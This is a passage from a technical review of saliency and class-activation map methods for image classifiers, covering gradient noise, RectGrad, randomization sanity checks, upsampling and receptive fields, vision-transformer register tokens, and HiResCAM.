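| Explanation | What it says | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful description | The scattered pixels really matter to the network's decision | None needed |
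| Discontinuity | The gradient jumps between nearby images, so its value at any one image is partly arbitrary | Average over nearby images |
| Saturation | Important pixels have small derivatives because the score has leveled off | Compare the image with a reference |
| Irrelevant features | Features that hardly affect the decision still pass through the ReLUs, and gradient flows back to them | Block these features in the backward pass |

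Several of these explanations could be true at once. Kim and colleagues object that researchers had built methods around discontinuity and saturation without testing whether either causes the noise.

A gradient map can be speckled even when the gradient has no discontinuities. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is the same for every image, so it never jumps. But if the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, and SmoothGrad returns the same noise because every noisy copy of the image has the same gradient. Jumps therefore explain why a map changes from one image to the next, but don't fully explain why it varies from pixel to pixel.

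Saturation explains why important pixels can be dark, but not why the background is bright. It could still make background noise more visible, since software often scales a map to its largest values before displaying it.

### A patch that carries no information

Kim and colleagues used the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to test whether the noise faithfully describes the network. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values and trained a small convolutional network on the altered images. In the version they used for measurements, the patch was the same in every image, so it carried no information about the class. Test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on the original images.

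The gradient maps were still clearly nonzero inside the patch. Kim and colleagues looked only at its inner 8×8 pixels, because the 3×3 filters of the first layer mix the edge of the patch with the rest of the image. They conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful", but add that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise.

The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that say nothing about the class. It does not show that the map is wrong about the network. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the score

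S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and x₂ is 0.6 in every training image. With w₂ = 0 and b = 1, the last two terms add up to 1. With w₂ = 1 and b = 0.4, they also add up to 1, so both versions fit the training data equally well. In the second version, the derivative for x₂ is 1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 really would raise the score by 0.1. Training gave the network no reason to ignore x₂, because x₂ never changed.

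Another reason is that a convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to edges in the photograph also responds to edges in the patch. Only the later, fully connected layers could learn to ignore the patch's corner. A more direct test of the map would be to change the patch in a trained network's input and see whether the scores change as the gradient predicts.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images. They then removed responses from the feature maps in random order, either on the object or in the background, and measured how far the correct class's score stayed above the next highest score. Removing object features reduced this lead more than removing background features did. Yet in the feature maps they inspected, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features.

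This supports their explanation, because the gradient can reach a pixel only through ReLUs that are on, and these were on in the background too. However, the only evidence of how often this happens is visual, and Kim and colleagues left measuring it for later. Background features may also matter somewhat, even if they matter less than the object.

### Three other rules for the backward pass

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes what happens at each ReLU in the backward pass. Two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, do the same. (Deconvolution is also the name of a layer that enlarges feature maps, but here it means a way of making pictures.)

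Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, a = max(0, z) the value that leaves it, and R the value that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Each method either passes R on or replaces it with zero:

- **Gradient:** pass R if z > 0.
- **Deconvolution:** pass R if R > 0.
- **Guided Backpropagation:** pass R if z > 0 and R > 0.
- **RectGrad:** pass R if a × R > τ, where τ is a threshold.

For four units, the rules give:

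| z | a | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation | RectGrad, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the gradient column contains derivatives, so, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, it is less clear what the maps from the other rules measure. They compared eight combinations of backward rules and found that dropping negative values of R was what brought out the edges of objects.

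Guided Backpropagation is RectGrad with τ = 0. Since a is never negative, a × R is above zero only if both a and R are, and a is above zero exactly when z is. To get Deconvolution, we also add a tiny positive number ε to a, so that (a + ε) × R is above zero whenever R is, even if the unit was off. This is why the third unit passes 1.5 under Deconvolution. RectGrad ends by multiplying the result for each pixel by the pixel's value and setting negative products to zero, so the older methods match it only if they end the same way.

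RectGrad sets τ separately in each layer, at a chosen percentile of a × R. For a photograph of a butterfly, the map hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most units are off and τ stays near zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the map showed the butterfly and some nearby flowers or grass. Above the 95th, little remained except the spots on the butterfly's wings. How much of the scene appears important therefore depends on the percentile the user chooses.

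RectGrad also ignores evidence against the class. Kim and colleagues give the example

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄

with activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The four terms are 3, 20, −100 and 0. With a strict threshold, RectGrad keeps only a₂, although a₃ has five times its effect. Kim and colleagues defend this choice because they want to explain why the chosen class had the highest score.

They then tested several methods by altering CIFAR-10 images according to each map and training new networks on the altered images. Removing the highest-ranked pixels should leave little accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should cost little:

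| Order of pixels | Accuracy left after removing the highest-ranked (lower is better) | Accuracy lost after removing the lowest-ranked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient map | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Gradient×input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Ranking pixels by the plain gradient did no better than ranking them at random. But this test measures which pixels a new network can use to identify the class. The original network may depend on different pixels, so even a map that described it perfectly could score badly on this test.

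In the patch experiment, RectGrad and DeepLIFT assigned the least attribution to the patch. DeepLIFT does not block irrelevant features the way RectGrad does, so its low score is hard to explain solely by the hypothesis that such features cause the noise.

### Sharp maps that partly copy the image

A map can also become cleaner by showing more of the photograph and less of the network. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that this happens with Guided Backpropagation in a simple network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer.

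Let y be a patch of the image, wᵢ the weights of filter i, and vᵢ the weight that connects the filter's response to the class score. For this patch, up to scale, the backward pass gives

- Σ vᵢ wᵢ for the gradient,
- Σ max(0, vᵢ) wᵢ for Guided Backpropagation,

where both sums cover only the filters that are on, meaning those with wᵢ · y > 0.

Each filter that is on has a positive component in the direction of the patch y, while its other components are as likely to be negative as positive. When many filters are averaged, the other components cancel, so the average filter points in the direction of y and looks like the patch. For a patch of two pixels with values 0.3 and 0.4, the average is proportional to (0.6, 0.8), so the brighter pixel gets the larger value.

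For the gradient, about half of the vᵢ are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel too and only random noise remains. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative vᵢ, so the patch remains. Together, the patches approximately reproduce the original image, whichever class we choose.

Deconvolution ignores which units were on, so in this network it also produces noise. Adding max-pooling makes the image reappear, because it sends values back to the position with the largest response, where the unit was usually on. Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions in random networks, including a random VGG-16. Small filters also help, since 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture of a cat than 70,000 units that each covered the whole image.

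In a trained VGG-16, the copy was only partial because its filters did not respond to some parts of the image. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharp maps in the Grad-CAM paper that looked almost the same for dog and cat.

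It is less certain that plain gradient maps distinguish classes well. Across 10,000 images, Nie and colleagues found that the gradient maps for two random classes were much farther apart than the Guided Backpropagation maps. But two maps of unrelated noise would also be far apart, so the distance alone doesn't settle the question. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye and found that in deeper layers even the gradient map barely depended on which unit they chose.

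Kim and colleagues reply that RectGrad avoids the problem. Its threshold depends on a × R, which does not have the bell-shaped distribution that Nie and colleagues' proof requires. When they altered images to fool a network, RectGrad's maps also usually changed. However, a method that does not meet a proof's assumptions can still behave as the proof describes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested RectGrad and seven other methods and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights of later layers.

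*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) summarizes their explanation that multiplying many matrices without negative entries gives a matrix that sends almost every starting point in the same direction. For example, take a backward pass in which each layer turns (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q). After five layers, a start of (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (122, 121) and a start of (0, 1) for "dog" becomes (121, 122), so the two maps are almost identical. Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad do not strictly meet the condition because their weights can be negative. The paper therefore gives a different account that covers both methods, based on how closely the attributions line up with the input.

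### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues turned this concern into a test that works for any method. If a map is supposed to help someone debug a network, it has to depend on what the network learned. The model randomization test checks this as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the map again.
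3. Continue down towards the image, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a method's maps change when random values replace a network's trained weights. It applied the test to Inception v3 in 17 steps, and to smaller networks. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same throughout. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by an enlarged Grad-CAM map, also failed.

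With integrated gradients and gradient×input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, probably because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs changed almost at once, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero. The correlation stayed higher without the signs, which many displays drop, so whether these methods pass depends on whether the signs are kept.

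In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some attribution maps. A viewer who judges by appearance could easily accept such a picture as an explanation.

### What the randomization test misses

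Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise makes the test easier to pass. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch. It includes the factor

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that drew random dots and ignored the network would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues' own results suggest that smooth maps have the opposite problem. On Inception v3, SSIM placed Grad-CAM close to Guided Backpropagation, among the maps that changed least, although they judged that Grad-CAM passes.

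The test also assumes that randomizing the weights in the later layers should change the map a lot. Binder and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. In ResNet-34, the connections that skip a layer are unaffected when that layer's weights are randomized. After randomizing one late convolution, they found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

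Strong responses also tend to remain influential. If two groups contain the same number of responses, but those in one group are ten times as strong, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

Binder and colleagues also replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, although it fails the randomization test. A partial copy of the image that keeps only what the trained filters respond to might well highlight important regions, even if it can't show which class they support. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a map depends on the weights, not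 to rank the methods that pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images matters as well. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object near the center, so a random network's map may highlight the same object as a trained network's. They therefore combined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into pictures whose label depended on only one of the two. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the espresso when the network was trained and both halves when it was random.

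So Guided Backpropagation can reflect training. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image survive, because a network whose task never requires the baboon can learn to filter it out early. The result is not evidence that the method can reliably compare two classes in one photograph.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but their behavior depended on how the weights were randomized. Passing this test is weak evidence that the speckle is meaningful. A gradient map changes with the weights, as any derivative should, but its noise would help it pass even if the speckle meant nothing.

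### Recent accounts of the cause

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still give different explanations. Essafouri and colleagues blame shattered gradients. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), which concerns gradients at feature maps, cites both saturation and noise that grows during backpropagation. As a remedy, it sets the lowest values in the map to zero because they typically correspond to irrelevant background. This makes the picture cleaner but doesn't test whether the explanation is correct.

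Myana and colleagues describe irregular gradients as "baked in by training", because ordinary training rewards correct predictions but does not limit how the gradient varies between inputs. They still want to separate noise from the network's genuine sensitivity. But their method gives more weight to unusually large derivatives, so it could keep one that has no useful meaning.

There is good evidence that the noise depends partly on the trained weights. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that adversarially trained networks often have sharper and sparser gradients than ordinary ones. Backpropagation works the same way for both, so it can't be the only source of the noise. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ordinary classifiers learn features only weakly related to the class. If so, some of the noise may accurately show patterns that the network uses but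 people don't notice.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a network's predictions back to regions of individual training images, and their maps have the same kind of speckle. They write in an appendix that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise reflects real features of the network or the limits of the method. They also write there that abrupt changes in the gradient result from the network's piecewise-linear form and are often meaningless. They use SmoothGrad to reduce the noise, which makes the maps easier to read but can also remove real features if the noise contains any.

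## What is lost when a deep feature map is enlarged

CAM and Grad-CAM maps have little speckle, but they lose other information. The grid of a deep feature map is too coarse to show fine detail, and the response at a grid position may come from pixels outside the area that position covers in the enlarged picture. Grad-CAM also averages gradients over all positions before enlarging the map, which removes the differences in gradient between positions.

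### One value for every 1,024 pixels

Each cell in ResNet-50's final 7×7 grid corresponds to 32×32 = 1,024 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the enlarged map.

A row of seven cells can represent at most 3.5 cycles across the image. The finest possible pattern is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which repeats every 64 pixels and is usually too coarse to show a cat's stripes.

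Suppose two neighboring cells have the values 1 and 0. Their centers are 32 pixels apart, and at a distance of d pixels from the first center, bilinear upsampling gives

value = 1 − d/32

Nearest-neighbor interpolation instead copies each cell's value to every pixel in its block:

| Distance from the first center | Bilinear | Nearest-neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.875 | 1 |
| 12 pixels | 0.625 | 1 |
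| 20 pixels | 0.375 | 0 |
| 28 pixels | 0.125 | 0 |

Bilinear upsampling turns an object's boundary into a ramp and nearest-neighbor interpolation turns it into a sharp edge, but both place it halfway between the centers of two neighboring feature-map cells, wherever the object really ends.

Objects of different widths can also produce the same map. In a simplified network, a cell has the value 1 if its block contains any part of the object and 0 otherwise. An object 4 pixels wide and one 30 pixels wide, each inside the same block, both give the row 0, 1, 0. Bilinear upsampling turns this row into a peak 32 pixels wide at half its height, which is about right for the wide object and eight times too wide for the narrow one. In a real network, the wider object might produce a stronger response, but so could a clearer or more typical example of the narrow object, and a single number cannot distinguish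 the two cases. No rule can recover the width from the 49 values alone, so many learned upsamplers also use the photograph.

Nearest-neighbor maps look cruder than bilinear ones, but their visible blocks show how few values there are. Bicubic interpolation, which uses the 16 nearest cells, can even create values outside the range of the original cells. For the row 0, 0, 0, 1, a common version gives −0.06 halfway between the second and third cells. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object that the choice of interpolation changes the attributions and detaches them from the values the network computed.

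Bilinear upsampling also adds its own shapes. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) reports crosses and rhombuses in maps enlarged this way. If a single cell has the value 1 and all its neighbors are 0, the enlarged value falls to one half at 16 pixels from the center along a row or column, but at 13 pixels along a diagonal. The bright area is therefore a rounded rhombus, even if the object is a ball.

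Another way to get more cells is to enlarge the photograph before the network processes it. Jalwana and colleagues' method, CAMERAS, does this in seven steps, up to about 1,000×1,000 pixels, where ResNet-50 would produce a grid of about 32×32 cells. It skips any copy for which the predicted class changes, averages the feature maps and gradients from the others, and multiplies the two averages cell by cell. On a test of whether the map's highest point falls on the object, CAMERAS made up to 27.5% fewer errors than earlier methods. However, enlarging a photograph adds no detail and presents objects to the network at over four times their usual size, so the extra cells describe responses to a rather different input.

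### The pixels that influence a cell

Upsampling places each cell's value over the block of pixels beneath it. This would be correct if the cell depended only on that block, but its receptive field is usually much larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and sₗ is its stride. A filter of width k reaches k − 1 positions beyond a single one, and the earlier strides determine how many image pixels lie between neighboring positions. For ResNet-50, the layers add up as follows:

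| Layers | Extra positions | Pixels per position | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3×3 max-pooling | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stage 2, three 3×3 convolutions | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Stage 3, four 3×3 convolutions | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Stage 4, six 3×3 convolutions | 12 | 16 | 192 |
| Stage 5, three 3×3 convolutions | 6 | 32 | 192 |

With the one pixel at the start, the total is 483, more than twice the width of the image. Even a cell in the corner of the grid can respond to a pixel in the opposite corner of the photograph. (In the common version whose 3×3 filters have the strides, the formula gives 427.)

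The centers of the receptive fields can also differ from the centers of the blocks. Araujo and colleagues show that if every layer pads each side of its input by half the filter's width, rounded down, the receptive fields are centered on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. The usual bilinear upsampling places the cells in the middle of their blocks, near pixels 16, 48 and 80, so the enlarged map may sit about 16 pixels too far right and down. The actual shift depends on the trained weights, which may not be symmetric around the center.

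Not all pixels in the receptive field have the same influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. Take a row of pixels and three layers of width 3, with a stride of 1, no ReLUs and all weights equal to 1. The derivatives for the seven pixels in the receptive field are

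1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

because seven routes lead from the central pixel to the cell, and only one from each end. With more layers, the curve approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. After n layers, its standard deviation is √(2n/3), while the full receptive field is 2n + 1 pixels wide. For 24 layers, these are 4 and 49 pixels, and for 96 layers, 8 and 193. The region with real influence, called the effective receptive field, thus grows with depth but becomes a smaller share of the full one.

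The proof assumes that all layers have the same weights, or random weights with the same variance, and needs further assumptions to cover ReLUs. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by treating each layer as a step in which a pixel's value diffuses to its neighbors. But training changes the size of the region. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label street scenes. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective one grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training.

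In that network, neighboring cells are 16 pixels apart, so the effective receptive field spans about nine cells. Bilinear upsampling would spread a cell's value over only 32 pixels, far fewer than the cell responds to.

Upsampling is usually defended on the grounds that convolutional responses move with the object, but this doesn't show that the enlarged map lines up with the image. If a cat moves 32 pixels to the right, its responses move one cell to the right, and they would do the same in a map that always lay half a cell too far to the right. Mucsányi and colleagues call the enlarging step "not theoretically justified", although they find that the resulting maps do fairly well in tests. They also note that segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel, differ from classifiers. A segmentation network is trained on a correct answer at each position, which favors cells that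 describe what lies beneath them. A classifier with global average pooling is trained only on the total over all cells, and responses in other places could produce the same total.

### Gaussian upsampling

Kim, Koo and colleagues replace bilinear upsampling with a method based on the effective receptive field. Each cell spreads its value over the image as a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the contributions from all cells add up:

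L(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ exp(−[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yⱼ)²] / 2σ²)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the value of a cell and (xᵢ, yⱼ) is its position in the image. To find σ, the researchers averaged the gradient of the last feature map over many images and fitted a Gaussian to the result. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes a similar measurement, which averages only the positive gradients for a single cell.

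For VGG-16, which has a 14×14 grid, the Gaussian fit was very close (R² = 0.99), with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically, or about two cells. With a standard deviation of 32 pixels, a pixel 32 pixels from the center of a cell receives 61% of the cell's value, and one 64 pixels away receives 14%. With bilinear upsampling, the cell's contribution falls to zero at 16 pixels.

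Gaussian upsampling therefore makes the map even blurrier. A single cell becomes a spot 75 pixels wide at half its maximum value, compared with 16 pixels for bilinear upsampling, and two equal responses in the same row merge into one peak if they are less than 64 pixels apart. The wider spot better describes which pixels could have influenced each cell, but because the Gaussian is an average over many images, it does not show which of those pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

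Switching from bilinear to Gaussian upsampling had a mixed effect on faithfulness. Kim, Koo and colleagues kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels in each image and measured Average Drop, where lower is better. Grad-CAM improved from 47.9% to 43.6%, but Grad-CAM++ worsened from 45.6% to 47.8%.

A Gaussian would also be the wrong shape for some networks. DeepLab, a segmentation network, uses dilated filters, which leave gaps between the positions they cover. For example, a filter of width 3 centered on position 10 might cover positions 8, 10 and 12. If the only bright point in a row is at position 10, this filter responds when centered at 8, 10 or 12, but not at 9 or 11, so one point produces three separate responses. The receptive field causes the checkerboard pattern that Mucsányi and colleagues report in CAM maps for DeepLab, even when the object is in only one place.

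### Background patches that describe the whole image

Mucsányi and colleagues expect CAM to work poorly on vision transformers. Attention mixes tokens from all over the image, so they doubt that the final tokens still describe their own patches.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that this doubt is justified for a small group of tokens. They studied DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm (the token's length as a vector) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These outliers mostly appeared in patches that looked like their neighbors, such as plain background.

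To see what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple linear models on single tokens:

| Test | Ordinary tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicting the token's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average error in position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Correctly classifying aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Correctly classifying ImageNet photographs | 65.8% | 69.0% |

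Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A token from an empty patch of sky could then contain enough information to identify a plane elsewhere in the photograph. If that patch is bright in a map, it marks where the network stored the information, which may be far from where the information came from. Ordinary tokens still contain good information about their position, since the average error of 0.79 is less than the distance between neighboring patches.

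Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training the networks again with registers, which are extra tokens that do not belong to any patch. On one collection of photographs, this raised the score of a method that finds objects from the patch tokens from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2. With OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the outliers does not always help to locate objects.

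Retraining may not be necessary. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP network to fewer than ten units in one layer. By changing where such units were active, the researchers could move the outliers to any patches they chose. This is strong evidence that an outlier's position can be unrelated to the content of the patch beneath it. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image cleaned up the network's attention maps, which show how strongly the class token draws on each patch. Setting the units to zero instead reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network does need the information they carry.

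Darcet and colleagues had linked the outliers mainly to large models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found outliers in several small models. They also found bright spots in attention maps at tokens with ordinary norms, so a search for high norms would miss some of the misleading patches.

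Registers have drawbacks too. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) suggests that the class token may take its information from the registers instead of the patches, which could make it harder to trace a decision back to places in the image. Registers and outliers may also not be interchangeable. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) suggests that registers relate more closely to high-level concepts, and outliers to structure and texture. Some newer models make registers a permanent part of the design. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, uses them to share information across a series of images.

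Most of this evidence concerns attention maps and token norms, so its importance for Grad-CAM is less certain. Nishankar and colleagues took their tokens after a rescaling step, which largely evens out the norms. Rescaling cannot restore the lost information about a patch, so the map could still highlight a background cell for the wrong reason. But their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the object almost as well for ViT-B/16 as for ResNet-50, so outliers probably don't dominate the ViT-B/16 maps.

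### Grad-CAM's average over positions

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the class score's derivatives over all positions in the map. Suppose a map has two cells with values 3 and 1, and the derivatives of the class score with respect to them are +1 and −1. The average is 0, so neither cell contributes to the heatmap. Multiplying each value by its derivative instead gives 3 and −1, which shows that the first cell raised the score and the second lowered it.

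Averaging the derivatives can also highlight the wrong cell. If both cells have the value 3 and the derivatives are +3 and −1, the weight is 1 and Grad-CAM gives each cell a 3. The cell-by-cell products are 9 and −3, so one of the two highlighted cells lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, computes

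H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

and then, as in Grad-CAM, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the map. Despite the name, the grid has the same number of cells as before.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the class score, under two conditions. The user must apply it to the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer must follow. The score is then

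S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

where each position in each map has its own weight. The derivative with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is simply wₖ(i, j), so before the negative values are removed, the cells of H add up to S − b. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, and its map no longer matches the calculation.

These conditions exclude networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The guarantee holds for ResNet-50, but there HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, apart from scale, because the derivatives within each feature map are equal and averaging them changes nothing. HiResCAM is therefore a clear improvement only for networks that connect the last feature maps directly to the class scores, without pooling.

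Draelos and Carin modified two standard networks to fit this description and tested them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was always zero, but this follows from the proof, because the same formula defines those locations. People also compared the two kinds of map for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For 18 of the 20 classes, more answers chose Grad-CAM than HiResCAM as more focused on the object, so someone who judges by appearance would often prefer the less accurate map. On chest scans, Grad-CAM's error gave the impression that a network had recognized lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

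### When averaging helps

Jalwana and colleagues argue that using a separate derivative for each cell can make the map worse, because a small change in a response can greatly alter the derivative that weights it. Grad-CAM dampens this effect by averaging the derivatives. The objection does not apply in the cases covered by Draelos and Carin's proof, because the derivatives there are fixed weights. But with several fully connected layers and ReLUs, the derivatives at the last feature maps can change abruptly, as they do at the pixels. HiResCAM is then gradient×input applied to a deep layer instead of the image.

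Kim, Koo and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 support the objection. With bilinear upsampling and half the pixels visible, cell-by-cell products gave an Average Drop of 79.2%, much worse than Grad-CAM's 47.9%. Gaussian upsampling lowered this to 39.9%, the best result in the comparison. The researchers explain that averaging the derivatives also smooths the map, so without averaging, the upsampling has to smooth it. But the score may favor smooth maps, because a scattered selection of pixels breaks up the object even if each selected pixel matters.

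Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, applied HiResCAM to a network that finds seals in aerial photographs. This network also falls outside the guarantee. The map's highest point fell within the box around the seal in 69.7% of cases, compared with 94.7% for LayerCAM, a related method. Covering the seals made the detections disappear in 97% of the test images, so the network clearly depended on the seals. A point outside the box is not necessarily an error, but at least some of HiResCAM's misses probably were.

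### Cells are not pixels

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested both methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. In a version of VGG-16 with a 14×14 grid, they permanently set to zero all the weights that connected the lower nine rows of cells to the rest of the network. The upper five rows could still respond to pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence on the score.

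The researchers then made 200 test images with an animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. To measure how much a map highlighted the unseen area, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values there by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on composite photographs and 0.22 on generated images, although the correct value is zero. Grad-CAM computed its weights from derivatives in the upper rows but applied them to the lower rows too. Grad-CAM++ and five other methods also highlighted the unseen area.

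HiResCAM scored exactly zero because the derivatives in the lower nine rows were zero. But its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, including more than a third of the image that could still affect the score. HiResCAM correctly marked the unused cells, but upsampling also marked the pixels beneath them as unused.

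## Taking detail from earlier layers

The simplest way to get a finer map is to take it from an earlier layer. In ResNet-50, the stage 2 maps have 56×56 = 3,136 cells, each corresponding to 4×4 pixels, compared with 7×7 = 49 cells in the last stage. But early filters respond to edges and textures that many classes share. A vertical edge produces much the same response whether it belongs to a cat, a sofa or a door frame, so a map of these responses tends to outline the whole scene.

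In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of accuracy from using earlier layers by computing Grad-CAM after each of VGG-16's five stages. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They turned each map into a region with an automatic threshold and scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the region and the object divided by the total area they cover. The scores from the first stage to the last were 0.101, 0.109, 0.117, 0.140 and 0.253. Adding the enlarged maps from all five stages gave 0.216, worse than the last stage alone.

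### Avoiding the early layers

Jalwana and colleagues consider early layers too insensitive to class to be useful, and they object that combining layers requires a search for the best combination. CAMERAS, which enlarges the photograph instead, therefore uses only the last convolutional layer. Its formula is

C = ReLU(Σₖ W̄ₖ × Āₖ)

Āₖ is feature map k averaged over the different image sizes. W̄ₖ is the same average for the derivatives.

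The averaging dampens erratic derivatives, but multiplying the average value by the average derivative can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose that at one position a map has the value 4 and the derivative 0 at one image size, and the value 0 and the derivative 4 at another. The product is 0 at both sizes, but CAMERAS multiplies the two averages and gets 2 × 2 = 4.

The benefit also depends on the network. The table shows how often a map's highest point fell on the object:

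| | VOC, ResNet-50 | VOC, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4% | 86.6% | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| CAMERAS | 94.2% | 86.2% | 69.9% | 55.4% |

The gain was large for ResNet-50 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but small or absent for VGG-16. This test uses only one point per map, so it reveals little about fine detail.

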